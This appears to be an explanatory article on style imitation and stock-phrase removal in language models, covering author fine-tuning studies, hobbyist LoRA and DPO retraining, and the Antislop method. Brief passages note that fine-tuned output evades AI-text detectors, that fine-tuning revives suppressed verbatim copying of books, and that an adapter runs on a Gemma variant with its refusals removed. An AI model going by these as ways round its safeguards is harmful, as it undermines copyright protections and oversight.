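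These results conflict less with those of Maier and colleagues than they seem to. In both studies, the models fell short of the real author. Maier and colleagues report how much of the distance to the author a model covered on average, while Gupta and Ishihara test whether an imitation passes a fixed cut-off, which a model can miss even after covering most of that distance.

### Which habits carry over

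Wang and colleagues also built a profile of each author from features that software can count, such as kinds of words and patterns of syntax. When the models were given five samples, their blog posts were closest to the right author's profile 83% of the time, about the same as real posts (82%). But the software that compares pairs of texts accepted only 19% of those imitations. The models had evidently reproduced many of the countable features but missed something else that distinguishes one blogger from another.

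Register and sentence length seem to be among the easier features to change. GPT-6, for example, switched to clipped messages after seeing two invented examples. Vocabulary changes only partly, since a model can adopt a writer's informal words and still add too many of its own, as GPT-4o did. Zeng and Nini also cite an experiment with product reviews in which ChatGPT kept returning to its usual exaggerated vocabulary.

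Small irregularities are probably harder to imitate. One of Baumler's participants never put a space after a comma. When this person added two lines containing two such commas and a typo to a draft, its similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the slips, the similarity fell to 0.70. A model trained to write tidy prose may well leave out such slips, even when the samples contain them.

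Matching how often a writer uses a feature is also easier than matching what they use it for. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and did the same, but forensic linguists saw that his had a different grammatical function from hers. A model that learns from a few samples to use semicolons often could easily make the same mistake.

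## Fine-tuning on one author's complete works

When a model imitates an author from samples, habits of its default style tend to show through. Fine-tuning can change these habits because it changes the model's weights. The usual method for prose is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give a model a prompt and the exact text it should have written, and train it to make that text more probable. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained 30 versions of GPT-4o this way, each on the books of one living author, and had readers compare the output with imitations by trained writers.

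### Turning books into training examples

The researchers bought e-books of each author's complete works, converted them to plain text and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words that could stand alone. They then used GPT-4o to describe each passage, covering the characters, the events in order and whether the narration was in the first or third person. In each training example, the prompt was an instruction to write a passage of a certain length with the described content in the author's style, and the target was the author's original passage.

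For example, a memoir by Annie Ernaux begins "My father tried to kill my mother one Sunday in June", which GPT-4o's description renders as "The father attempted to harm the mother one Sunday in June". The description keeps the facts but not Ernaux's prose, so a model that learns to reconstruct the original from it mostly learns how she writes.

During training, the model predicts the passage one token at a time. Its error is

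loss = −Σ ln P(token_t | prompt, tokens before t)

which is small when the model gives high probability to the author's own words. After each passage, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Most of the models went through their author's books three times. Four authors with long or numerous books, including Haruki Murakami and Margaret Atwood, needed only one pass.

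The effect on style is easiest to see in the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, a training step pushes that token's score in proportion to

(1 if the author used token i, otherwise 0) − p_i

Suppose an author wrote "She put down the cup." and the model, after "cup", gives a probability of 0.5 to a comma (as in "She put down the cup, her hands trembling"), 0.3 to a full stop and 0.1 to "and". Training then gives the full stop a push of +0.7, the comma −0.5 and "and" −0.1. The wrong continuation with the highest probability gets the strongest downward push.

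Fine-tuning can change habits that nobody has noticed, whereas a ban in a prompt covers only the habits that somebody has named. A Carnegie Mellon University study found that GPT-4o uses passives that don't mention who acted, such as "the door was closed", at half the human rate. The models in that study also used nouns made from verbs or adjectives 1.5 to 2 times as often as people do. Few users would think to ask for more passives, but training on a novelist's books pulls the model towards the rate at which that novelist uses them.

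Training that corrects one sentence also changes how the model writes others, because they all depend on the same weights. Mentions of goblins spread this way by accident in OpenAI's models, but fine-tuning on an author's works is meant to spread changes in style. More training on human prose can therefore plausibly undo much of what post-training did to a chatbot's style.

### Imitations by writers and by models

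The study covered 50 authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Kazuo Ishiguro. Doctoral students in English literature picked 20 sample excerpts for each author and described the author's style. The human competitors were 28 writers from leading American graduate creative writing programmes, who earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. For each author, three of them tried to recreate a particular passage in up to 450 words, using the samples, the style notes and a detailed account of what happens in the passage.

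In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the writers for all 50 authors. The fine-tuned condition covered 30 of those authors. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, recreating a passage that the researchers had kept out of its training data.

The 28 writers also judged excerpts, though never their own, alongside 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain. The judges saw one human and one AI excerpt without labels and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The writers made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgements.

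Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If a reader chooses the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds of that choice are p / (1 − p). Their ratio divides these odds by the odds of choosing the human excerpt. A reader who rejects one excerpt has to choose the other, so

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

p = √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio))

An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI excerpt in 74% of comparisons, nearly three times as often as the human one. The square root of 8.16 is about 2.86, and 2.86 / 3.86 gives 0.74. The paper calls this an "8-fold preference", which is easy to misread as readers choosing the AI excerpt eight times as often.

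| Readers | Question | Odds ratio, prompted | AI chosen, prompted | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | AI chosen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained | Better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General | Better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The trained readers reversed their preference on both questions. The change was very large on style, but they favoured the fine-tuned models only moderately on quality (95% confidence interval 52% to 64%).

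General readers already thought the prompted excerpts were better written than the human ones, and saw no difference in closeness to the author. They also hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.26, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the trained readers.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same experiment with an earlier group of 131 general readers, so their paper isn't an independent replication. They say the experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of prompted cases and AI writing in 62% of fine-tuned ones. Those figures are higher than the 73% and 58% in the latest version of the main paper, possibly because Chakrabarty and Dhillon count the majority verdict of the three experts who judged each pair. In their written explanations, general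 readers mostly praised flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. When the researchers told the experts which excerpts were AI-written, many said they no longer trusted their own judgement of good prose.

The prompted figures average three models, but only GPT-4o was fine-tuned, because the other two companies didn't offer fine-tuning through their APIs at the time. This matters little for the main comparison. Trained readers chose prompted GPT-4o 32% of the time on style and 19% on quality, so fine-tuning raised both figures by about 40 percentage points. However, the prompted condition included 20 authors whom the fine-tuned one left out.

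### One character's email, three ways

One of the passages comes from Tony Tulathimutte's *Rejection*. A man named Kant comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows, expects disaster and gets mild encouragement. Prompted GPT-4o compared the following weeks to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle" and ended with a remark about a hero's journey that lacked a villain. All three experts preferred the human version. One objected that GPT-4o's ending explained what the paragraph had already shown. Chatbots often do this in much plainer writing too.

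The fine-tuned version has Kant's friends and relatives reply with "just kind of a turbocharged Like button". Like Tulathimutte's book, it is crude, digressive and full of internet slang. All three experts preferred it to the same human excerpt. Post-training usually steers a model away from such a voice.

Tulathimutte was nevertheless the one author whose style the fine-tuned model clearly failed to match. All readers together chose the AI excerpt in only 18% of the style judgements for him. They chose it in more than half for each of the other 29 authors, and in 98% for Roxane Gay. On quality, they chose it in most of the judgements for 28 authors and in just under half for Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee. General readers made seven eighths of these judgements, so the figures for individual authors mostly reflect those readers' taste.

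### Detectors and clichés

Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any human-written excerpt at the threshold the researchers used.

Since each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, 3% means one excerpt out of 30. If Pangram's true detection rate for such texts were 10%, it would still flag at most one excerpt in a sample of 30 about 18% of the time. The fall from 97% is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact rate is uncertain.

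Other work supports both parts of the result. The Decoder describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated authors from five real passages by each. Pangram missed only one of the 99 fiction imitations but many more of the scientific texts, so it can still recognise fiction that newer models write from samples. *When Detection Fails* reports that detection of social media posts written by fine-tuned models drops steeply when the detectors' developers have no access to the model used.

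Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for features that might explain why trained readers disliked the texts that Pangram flagged. The strongest was cliché density:

cliché density = 100 × (words in clichés / words in the excerpt)

Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each excerpt, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and only phrases that both accepted counted. Cliché density had a correlation of 0.60 with Pangram's score. In the prompted condition, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high score and rejection by trained readers. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

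The paper concludes that fine-tuning reversed the preferences because it removed these quirks. Removing them probably did contribute, but the analysis doesn't fully support the conclusion. Pangram gave most human excerpts a score near 0 and most prompted AI excerpts a score near 1, so the finding that readers disliked high-scoring texts is largely the same as the finding that they preferred human ones. Clichés also explain only about a sixth of the link between scores and preferences. After fine-tuning, hardly any AI excerpts had high scores, which leaves little data for estimating how a high score affects preferences.

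### What an author's model costs

Fine-tuning GPT-4o cost $25 per million training tokens. The researchers put the median cost per author at $81, with a range of $25 to $276, including $3 to generate 100,000 words, the length of a novel. They estimate that the writers in the study would charge $25,000 for the same number of words, about 300 times as much.

The comparison is between raw text, in a few hundred separate excerpts, and a manuscript. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that their figure excludes the human work of steering, assembling and editing the output. It also leaves out the price of the books and of the GPT-4o calls that produced the descriptions. These extra costs may be small for someone who wants short texts in a certain style, but for a novel, the editing could easily cost more than everything else together.

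Fine-tuning on more text by an author did not produce better results. The amount of text ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. It explained less than 2% of the differences between authors on either question. The researchers infer that a consistent style matters more than a large body of work.

With only 30 authors, however, the researchers could have missed a real effect. Their 95% confidence interval for style runs from a loss of 19 percentage points to a gain of 37 for an extra 10 million tokens. Tulathimutte had both the smallest corpus and by far the worst style score, but one author isn't enough to establish a pattern. The result makes it plausible that two or three books are often enough, but it doesn't show whether a folder of emails would be.

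### Advantages on the machine's side

The fine-tuned models were trained on nearly everything their author had published, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered from their own reading. The writers were also imitating another author, which is not what most of them do best. The experiment therefore compares imitations by models with imitations by people. It doesn't show that readers would prefer a fine-tuned model's writing to Han Kang's own, or to a good writer's original work.

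The researchers also regenerated any fine-tuned excerpt that left out required content or copied from the original passage. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, typing errors, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned output. The paper mentions no such editing for the human excerpts, and the judges saw the misspelling "fanatasizing" in the one about Kant. An error like that could lose a writer some votes on quality, especially among readers who value smoothness, but it is unlikely to explain the result on style.

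All three models are now old, and a newer one might match the writers without fine-tuning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already close with prompting alone, as trained readers preferred its excerpts on quality 43% of the time, with a confidence interval that includes 50%. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 as independent support. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. That is close to the 57% of general readers who preferred prompted AI text in the study, so the quiz supports the finding about general readers better than the finding about fine-tuning. They also cite a *New Yorker* article in which accomplished novelists had trouble telling fine-tuned imitations from human prose.

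The judges did not know which texts were AI-generated. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether the judges would still prefer the AI excerpts if they knew, but add that a low price might persuade people to buy AI writing anyway.

### Longer texts and invented plots

The excerpts were short, and the prompt supplied the plot. For one passage by Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, it specified the dinner party, the white wine, the subject of the heroine's speech and where the scene should end. The researchers argue that choosing words, syntax and narrative voice is still creative work, that novelists build books from passages of this size, and that models will eventually manage longer texts.

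Machine fiction may be hardest to disguise in its plot. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,272 human short stories and had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write stories of about 5,000 words from the same premises. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered questions about the construction of every story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the hero's choice decides the ending. A classifier using 257 such features, and none of style, separated human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. It scored 93.9 on stories edited to change their style. The machine stories explained their themes too much and kept to tidy, single plots.

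Editing a story's style and fine-tuning a model on an author both mainly change the sentences. A model that has learned to turn detailed descriptions into Adichie's prose has had little training in deciding what should happen. If it had to invent its own scenes, it might well produce a typical chatbot plot in convincing sentences, but neither study tests this.

One answer is to train on planning as well. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) summarised human-written books at several levels of detail, then trained a model to work in the opposite direction, from a prompt through increasingly detailed plans to the full text. They report that it outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in an evaluation of writing quality. This suggests that training on human books also helps with longer texts, and still gives an advantage over newer models.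 The evaluation didn't include books by human novelists, so it doesn't show how the model's books compare with theirs.

### Copied passages

A model could also sound like an author by repeating the author's sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared each of their 30 fine-tuned excerpts with the author's complete works. They found no matching phrases for five authors. Ishiguro had the highest overlap, at 10.2% of the words, though some of the matching words came from the description in the prompt. For Colson Whitehead, the overlap was 30 words in two phrases, so at least one phrase was 15 words or longer. The excerpts are therefore mostly new text, although the researchers had already replaced any that copied from the passage being imitated.

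The researchers wrote the paper with copyright lawsuits in mind. US courts consider the effect on the market for the original when deciding whether copying is fair use. The researchers argue that training a model on one author's collected works to imitate that author should not count as fair use, even if the output copies nothing.

Chakrabarty and Ginsburg later worked on a larger test of copying, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to turn plot summaries into full prose, then searched the output for text from books left out of the training. When they trained and tested on the same author, matching runs of at least five words covered 35% of a left-out book on average. For GPT-4o without fine-tuning, the figure was about 7% across all the test books.

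The 35% figure overstates how much copied text a person would get in a single excerpt, because it combines 100 attempts at every passage. Also, 90% of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words, many of which could be common phrases. Runs of ten words or more covered about 3.6% of a book. But 35% is an average, and across all the experiments the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

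Most of this text can't have come from the fine-tuning data. A model trained only on Murakami's novels reproduced passages from books by more than 30 other authors. Training on Virginia Woolf had a similar effect, but training on machine-written stories had very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that the books were already stored in the weights from pre-training. In Llama 3.1 405B, whose base version is public, post-training had suppressed the copying and fine-tuning brought much of it back. The same kind of training that removes a model's chatbot style can also undo this suppression.

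Liu and colleagues warn that people who build models to write in an author's style may infringe copyright without knowing it. Comparing the output with that author's books, as the original study did, would catch only some of the copying, because the copied sentences may belong to other writers.

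## Hobbyist and open-source retraining to remove stock phrases

Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service, which doesn't give customers the model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it on their own hardware, and a community of hobbyists does this to get better fiction and role-play. In role-play, the user and the model write a story together, each speaking for different characters.

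*State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Role-play made up 52% of the use of open-source models, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI.

### What hobbyists dislike in default prose

Drummer, a software engineer, started retraining models in mid-2024 to improve their literary abilities, and now runs a chat community with more than 9,000 members. Drummer thinks that companies optimise their models for purposes other than fiction, and lists "forced positivity", moralising, refusals and rigid formatting among the faults to look for. The complaint about positivity is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that their finished assistant wrote much less conflict into its stories than human authors did.

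Hobbyists complain about stock phrases, which they call "slop". In model-written fiction, characters often speak in voices "barely above a whisper" and hold each other's gaze, and many heroines are called Elara. A reader may not mind these phrases in one story, but a role-play user reads thousands of replies from the same model and sees them repeatedly.

### Retraining a model at home

Training all the weights of a large model takes much more memory than running it, because the software stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapter method Boggia used against "not X but Y", avoids most of this extra memory use by freezing those weights and training only the small matrices B and A. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is a setting called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 32, B and A have 262,144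 in total, or 1.6% as many.

A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to about four bits each, which shrinks a 14-billion-parameter model from about 28 GB to 7 GB. Featherless' *Qwen3 Gutenberg Encore 14B* describes training a fiction model of this size on a single RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. An earlier, smaller model, *llama-3-gutenberg-8B*, was trained in 2024 on a more powerful data-centre card rented through Google Colab.

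Adapters are also easy to share. *Gemma4 Gutenberg 31B LoRA*, an adapter for Google's Gemma 4 by nbeerbower, another prolific hobbyist, takes up about 2 GB, while the model takes up about 62 GB. Users load the adapter onto their own copy of Gemma. nbeerbower reports that it also works on a version of Gemma modified to remove its refusals, and that the adapter determines the prose voice on either version.

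Gryphe's *Gemma-4-31B-StyleTune* (2026) takes a different shortcut. Gryphe trained only the output layer, one of the model's 834 blocks of weights, overnight on consumer hardware. This layer multiplies the final activations h by a vector w_i for each token i to get that token's raw score:

z_i = w_i · h

Changing the vectors changes which words the model prefers, but not anything it computes beforehand. By Gryphe's own count, clichés in replies to 200 role-play prompts fell from 1.23 to 0.52 per 100 words.

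Retraining the output layer could affect Gemma's other abilities, because the model uses that layer to choose every token, including those in a sum or a recipe. Gryphe says all of these abilities are intact because they don't reside in the output layer, but reports no tests of such tasks. A smaller Gemma model became unstable after a second pass through the training data, so Gryphe went back to a single pass for *Gemma-4-26B-A4B-StyleTune-V2*. That model produced 52% fewer clichés than the original, compared with 54% fewer for the unstable version.

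### Training on public-domain novels

Many hobbyists train on old novels from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. In July 2026, nbeerbower's *Inkling-Gutenberg-DPO-LoRA* applied this approach to Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. Inkling is far too large for a home computer, so nbeerbower used Tinker, a hosted training service.

The training data consisted of 3,719 pairs of passages, one from a novel and one machine-written. The method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the chosen text c in each pair over the rejected text r:

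margin = β · [ln(P(c) / P₀(c)) − ln(P(r) / P₀(r))]

loss = −ln σ(margin)

P is the probability the model gives a text during training, P₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β controls how far the model may drift. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two texts change relative to each other, so training can reduce it by making both less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. This may be why Boggia's adapter learned to rank plain text higher but still wrote "not X but Y" as often as before.

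After one training pass, nbeerbower's model ranked the novel first in every pair. This is an easy test, since a model could pass it by favouring old-fashioned vocabulary. Perplexity on held-out text fell only from about 6.0 to 5.4.

The margin reached 21, although a margin of 5 would already make the loss negligible. In nbeerbower's *Inkling-Gutenberg-DPO*, the notes on a ready-to-run version link this large margin to a side effect in which the model gets stuck in loops if the software always picks the most probable token. nbeerbower recommends a temperature of 0.7 to 0.9 and a penalty on repeated words. The sample output is about an old lighthouse keeper whose lantern "had burned for forty-seven years without fail". The output's first sentence contains a pair of em dashes, which could come from Inkling's default style or from the novels.

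ConicCat made *Gemma4-GarnetV2-31B* by training Gemma 4 to reproduce book passages from prompts reconstructed from those passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues had used much the same method. ConicCat cannot release part of the data because the books are still in copyright. The training data also includes general instructions and answers, since a model trained only on fiction tends to lose the ability to follow instructions.

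ConicCat promises "markedly less AI slop" but gives no figures. nbeerbower is more cautious about another Gemma model, *Gemma4 Gutenberg 31B*, and tells users to expect "a consistent literary lean rather than a night-and-day transformation".

### Sharing, merging and ranking models

Hobbyists publish their models on Hugging Face, each with a descriptive page called a model card, and others build on them. People had made 12 further fine-tunes of Drummer's Cydonia 24B v4.3, 31 compressed copies for smaller computers, and 23 merges, which combine the weights of several models without further training.

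MRockatansky, in *Anthology 31B*, merged three writing models based on Gemma 4, including one of nbeerbower's Gutenberg models. The method, Model Stock, starts from the original weights W₀ and moves part of the way towards the average W̄ of the fine-tuned models:

W = W₀ + t · (W̄ − W₀), where t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

N is the number of models and θ is the typical angle between the changes training made to them. If three models changed in fairly different directions, with cos θ = 0.2, then t is about 0.43. The method averages the models and then moves the result back towards ordinary Gemma, so any one model's style will probably be weaker in the merge. MRockatansky, however, writes that the method preserves each model's literary strengths instead of averaging them out.

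These models have no agreed ranking, but users can compare them by download counts, testers' comments and benchmarks in which another model grades stories. Drummer's model card for Cydonia quotes several testers who praise its prose, its memory for characters and how rarely they need to regenerate a reply. These are selected comments from a community that formed around the developer, and the testers knew which model they were using.

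Cydonia v4.3 had 4,087 downloads in a month, while Gryphe's and nbeerbower's models had a few dozen each. People also use some of these models through paid services. The directory Enterprise DNA reports that the earlier Cydonia v4.1 processed 91.4 million tokens on OpenRouter in one day, which would have cost at most about $46 at the listed prices.

Numbers on model cards also need to be read with care, because usually only the developer has checked them. *qwen35 9b antidoom qlora*, an adapter that reduces endless repetition, had to be completely remeasured in August 2026 after its developer found that 70% of the original test set was contaminated.

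### Measuring which phrases a model overuses

Most of these developers choose good prose to train on and hope that the stock phrases disappear. In *Antislop*, Sam Paech and colleagues instead find the phrases first, then remove them one by one. They released the paper in October 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it for 2026.

They have a model write many stories and compare how often each word or phrase occurs there and in human writing:

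overuse ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

Gemma 3 12B uses the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. For example, the ratio would be 85,000 if people used the name once in every 100 million words and the model used it 85 times in every 100,000.

The ratio is a poor guide to what readers will notice, because words that people rarely write can have very high ratios. Another developer, Rosmine, lists GPT-5's habits with a ratio of about 45 for "corridors" and only about 5 for the em dash, which people also use often. Raw counts are also useful. One of Mistral's small models used "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 writing prompts.

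Different models overuse many of the same words and phrases. Of 67 models, 66 had "flickered" among their 120 most overused words, and 46 had "voice barely whisper" among their top 40 three-word phrases (the software drops small words such as "above" and "a").

The results for single words are less reliable than those for phrases, because Paech and colleagues compared words with a general frequency list but compared phrases with human fiction from Reddit and Project Gutenberg. The list of overused words includes "muttered", "nodded" and "whispered", which one would expect to find in human-written stories too.

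### Catching a phrase while the model writes

The simplest way to stop a model from using a list of stock phrases is to forbid the tokens that the phrases begin with. But tokens are often fragments of words. If a model writes "Elara" as "El" and "ara", forbidding "El" may also rule out "Eleanor" and "Elbow". *Antislop* reports that token banning becomes unusable with a list of 2,000 patterns.

The Antislop sampler lets the model write normally and checks the text against the list. When a banned phrase appears, the software goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability, before rescaling, is

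p_new = p · 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Suppose a name starts with a token that has a probability of 0.60. At s = 0.1, this falls to 0.06. The other tokens still add up to 0.40, so after rescaling the name has a probability of 0.06 / 0.46, or 13%. At s = 1, the ban is practically absolute.

The software intervenes only where the full phrase has appeared, so "El" remains available everywhere else. A moderate ban also lets the model use a banned word when nothing else fits. Suppose a user requests an essay on tapestry weaving, with "tapestry" on the list and s = 0.2. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. A common sampling rule excludes any token with less than a tenth of the most likely token's probability. "Mural" is still below that threshold, so the model writes "Tapestry"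 again. The software then ignores that instance to avoid a loop.

To test the sampler, Paech and colleagues asked for stories that had to contain a banned phrase exactly three times. At a strength setting of s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them fully when the prompt required them. An instruction such as "avoid clichés" doesn't give users comparable control over how strong the effect is.

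The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation. With 1,000 patterns on the list, the system produced 69% fewer tokens per second, so the same text took about three times as long. With 8,000 patterns, it produced 96% fewer and took about 25 times as long. These are worst cases, since few users need such long lists. The sampler also requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. Hobbyists use such tools, and one tester of an older Cydonia model, quoted by Drummer in *Cydonia 24B v4.2.0 GGUF*, found that it worked "extremely well with banned string/anti-slop samplers".

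### Training the phrases out

To avoid the slowdown, Paech and colleagues developed a training method called final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example containing the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase, and other tokens that had a reasonable probability at that point. Training then makes these alternatives more likely than the rejected token at that one position.

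The loss has three parts:

L = L_preference + λ₁ · L_others + λ₂ · L_targets

The first part makes the alternatives win. If y_c is the raw score of an alternative and y_r that of the rejected token, the gap is Δ = y_c − y_r, and the penalty is

ℓ = ln(1 + e^(m − Δ)), with weight w = (m − Δ) / m, kept between 0 and 1

L_preference = Σ wℓ / Σ w, summed over the alternatives

With the default margin m = 2, an alternative whose logit trails the rejected token's by 1 gets full weight and a penalty of about 3.0. One that leads by 1 gets half the weight and a penalty of 1.3. Once it leads by 2, making it about seven times as likely as the rejected token, its weight is zero and training stops pushing it higher, whereas DPO has no such cut-off.

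The second part keeps all the other tokens in the vocabulary close to their original scores y⁰:

L_others = average of (y_j − y_j⁰)² over the other tokens

Without it, training against "Elara" could disturb the scores of thousands of unrelated words.

The third part covers the alternatives and the rejected token. These have to move, so there is no penalty until a score has changed by more than a set amount τ:

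L_targets = average of max(|y_j − y_j⁰| − τ, 0)² over those tokens

In a test with the default settings, the rejected tokens' scores fell by 3.93 on average and the alternatives' scores rose by 1.23, while other scores moved by 0.26. For a typical pair, the alternative became about 170 times more likely relative to the rejected token.

Removing either safeguard sharply lowered writing quality. The original Gemma 3 12B scored 67.8 for quality, and the version retrained with the full method scored 67.9. Without an effective margin, the score fell to 19.6 and the output degenerated into single repeated words. Without the penalty on the target tokens, the score fell to 39.7. Making that penalty too strong kept quality high but removed only 56% of the banned patterns.

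### How FTPO compares with DPO

Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma with DPO on final-token pairs. A language model graded writing quality and the long stories, and vocabulary diversity is measured relative to the original model.

| Method | Patterns on the list | Suppressed | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
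| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO suppressed more of the patterns and reduced quality much less than DPO did. The table somewhat understates how well DPO can work, though, because DPO's results depend heavily on β. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns and β = 1, DPO reduced quality by less than 1% but suppressed only 75% of the patterns, while FTPO suppressed 94%.

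The training mostly preserved abilities other than writing. Gemma's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 59.0% to 55.9% when it was trained to suppress 2,000 patterns, but didn't fall with 8,000, so the drop may be noise. Training damaged Llama 3.3 70B more easily, and the model tended to repeat itself afterward. The researchers therefore trained only its output layer, the part Gryphe also chose, and suppressed only 66% of the patterns.

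Other developers have adapted FTPO. The anti-repetition adapter for Qwen uses it, and Featherless' *gemma 3 12b it antislop de* describes a version for German marketing copy. The German version's output still needs a human editor to correct the grammar, so suppressing phrases aggressively can harm the writing in ways that English-language tests don't reveal.

### What a list of phrases misses

According to the card for *gemma 3 12b it antislop*, Paech's retrained model, the method doesn't address "stylistic or thematic slop", which would include a tendency to end every scene with a moral. Sentence patterns fall between stock phrases and this kind of slop. Paech and colleagues wrote search patterns for "not X but Y", and the sampler used these to remove every detectable instance from a small Qwen model's text. Such patterns can also match harmless contrasts, as Boggia's program did.

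Banning one overused phrase can make another overused. In the example with the name, suppose that the runner-up was "Lyra", with a probability of 0.20. After the ban at s = 0.1, its probability rises to 0.20 / 0.46, or 43%, so Lyra may become overused in turn. The software can run a second round with the first bans in place to look for newly overused phrases, but in the published settings for the list of 2,000 patterns, that round can't add any. The suppression figures count only the patterns on the list, so they wouldn't reveal a replacement. The diversity scores are some evidence that FTPO doesn't concentrate the model's vocabulary on a few substitutes.

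Models also overuse some words and patterns that are too ordinary to ban. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, Rosmine (2026) trained Qwen models on 185,000 human-written web texts using standard supervised fine-tuning. At a temperature of 0.8, the 14-billion-parameter model still used "is" 44% more often than the human writers, and capitalized "The" 90% more often. In 44% of its texts, three sentences in a row started with the same word, compared with 17% of human texts. At a temperature of 1, this repetition disappeared, but 36% of the texts contained stray non-English characters.

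Supervised fine-tuning corrects a model one token at a time, always after a stretch of human text. Rosmine argues that it therefore misses patterns that are only visible across many outputs, and has developed a method that trains on the whole distribution. One of the measures of success, maximum mean discrepancy, compares model texts x with human texts y:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

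Here k is the similarity of two texts and E is an average over pairs. The result is above zero if the model's texts resemble each other more than they resemble human texts. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Rosmine's method achieved 0.018, compared with 0.037 for the best ordinary fine-tuning. It also reduced the share of texts with repeated sentence openings to 19%, close to the human rate, but 8% of the texts still contained non-English characters.

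Rosmine sells training with this method and has not published the algorithm. The maker of *goated software^^*, who says they have no professional background in coding or mathematics, built an imitation from the description. It adds a penalty to the usual loss when the model's word frequencies across a batch of texts differ from those in human writing. The card has no measurements, so it isn't clear how well the imitation works.

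### Models as judges of prose

Paech and colleagues had a language model grade the writing on spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Most of these criteria detect faults, so the grades are fairly good evidence that FTPO doesn't damage a model's writing, but weak evidence that readers enjoy the result more. The researchers invite others to repeat the test with human raters.

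Rosmine's figures show how far a model judge's preferences can differ from a human standard. GPT-5.4 mini preferred GPT-5.4's texts to human-written ones in 98% of comparisons, Claude 4.6's in 94%, and those of Rosmine's own 14-billion-parameter model in only 37% to 40%. If the judge favors default chatbot prose, removing stock phrases could lower a model's grade.

nbeerbower also avoided a model's verdicts when selecting training pairs for Inkling. The prompts for the novels were reconstructed afterwards, and a judge might have rewarded the machine-written passage for following its prompt more closely.

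### Learning another model's style

Some hobbyists train models on a particular chatbot's outputs to copy its prose. In 2024, one group retrained all the weights of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write like Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus. Featherless' *Gemma 3 4b it Opusfied* describes a small 2026 model that learned its voice from texts by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Judging by the dataset names, about 1,260 examples came from Claude, and another model, GLM-5, supplied 8,000 for logic and mathematics.

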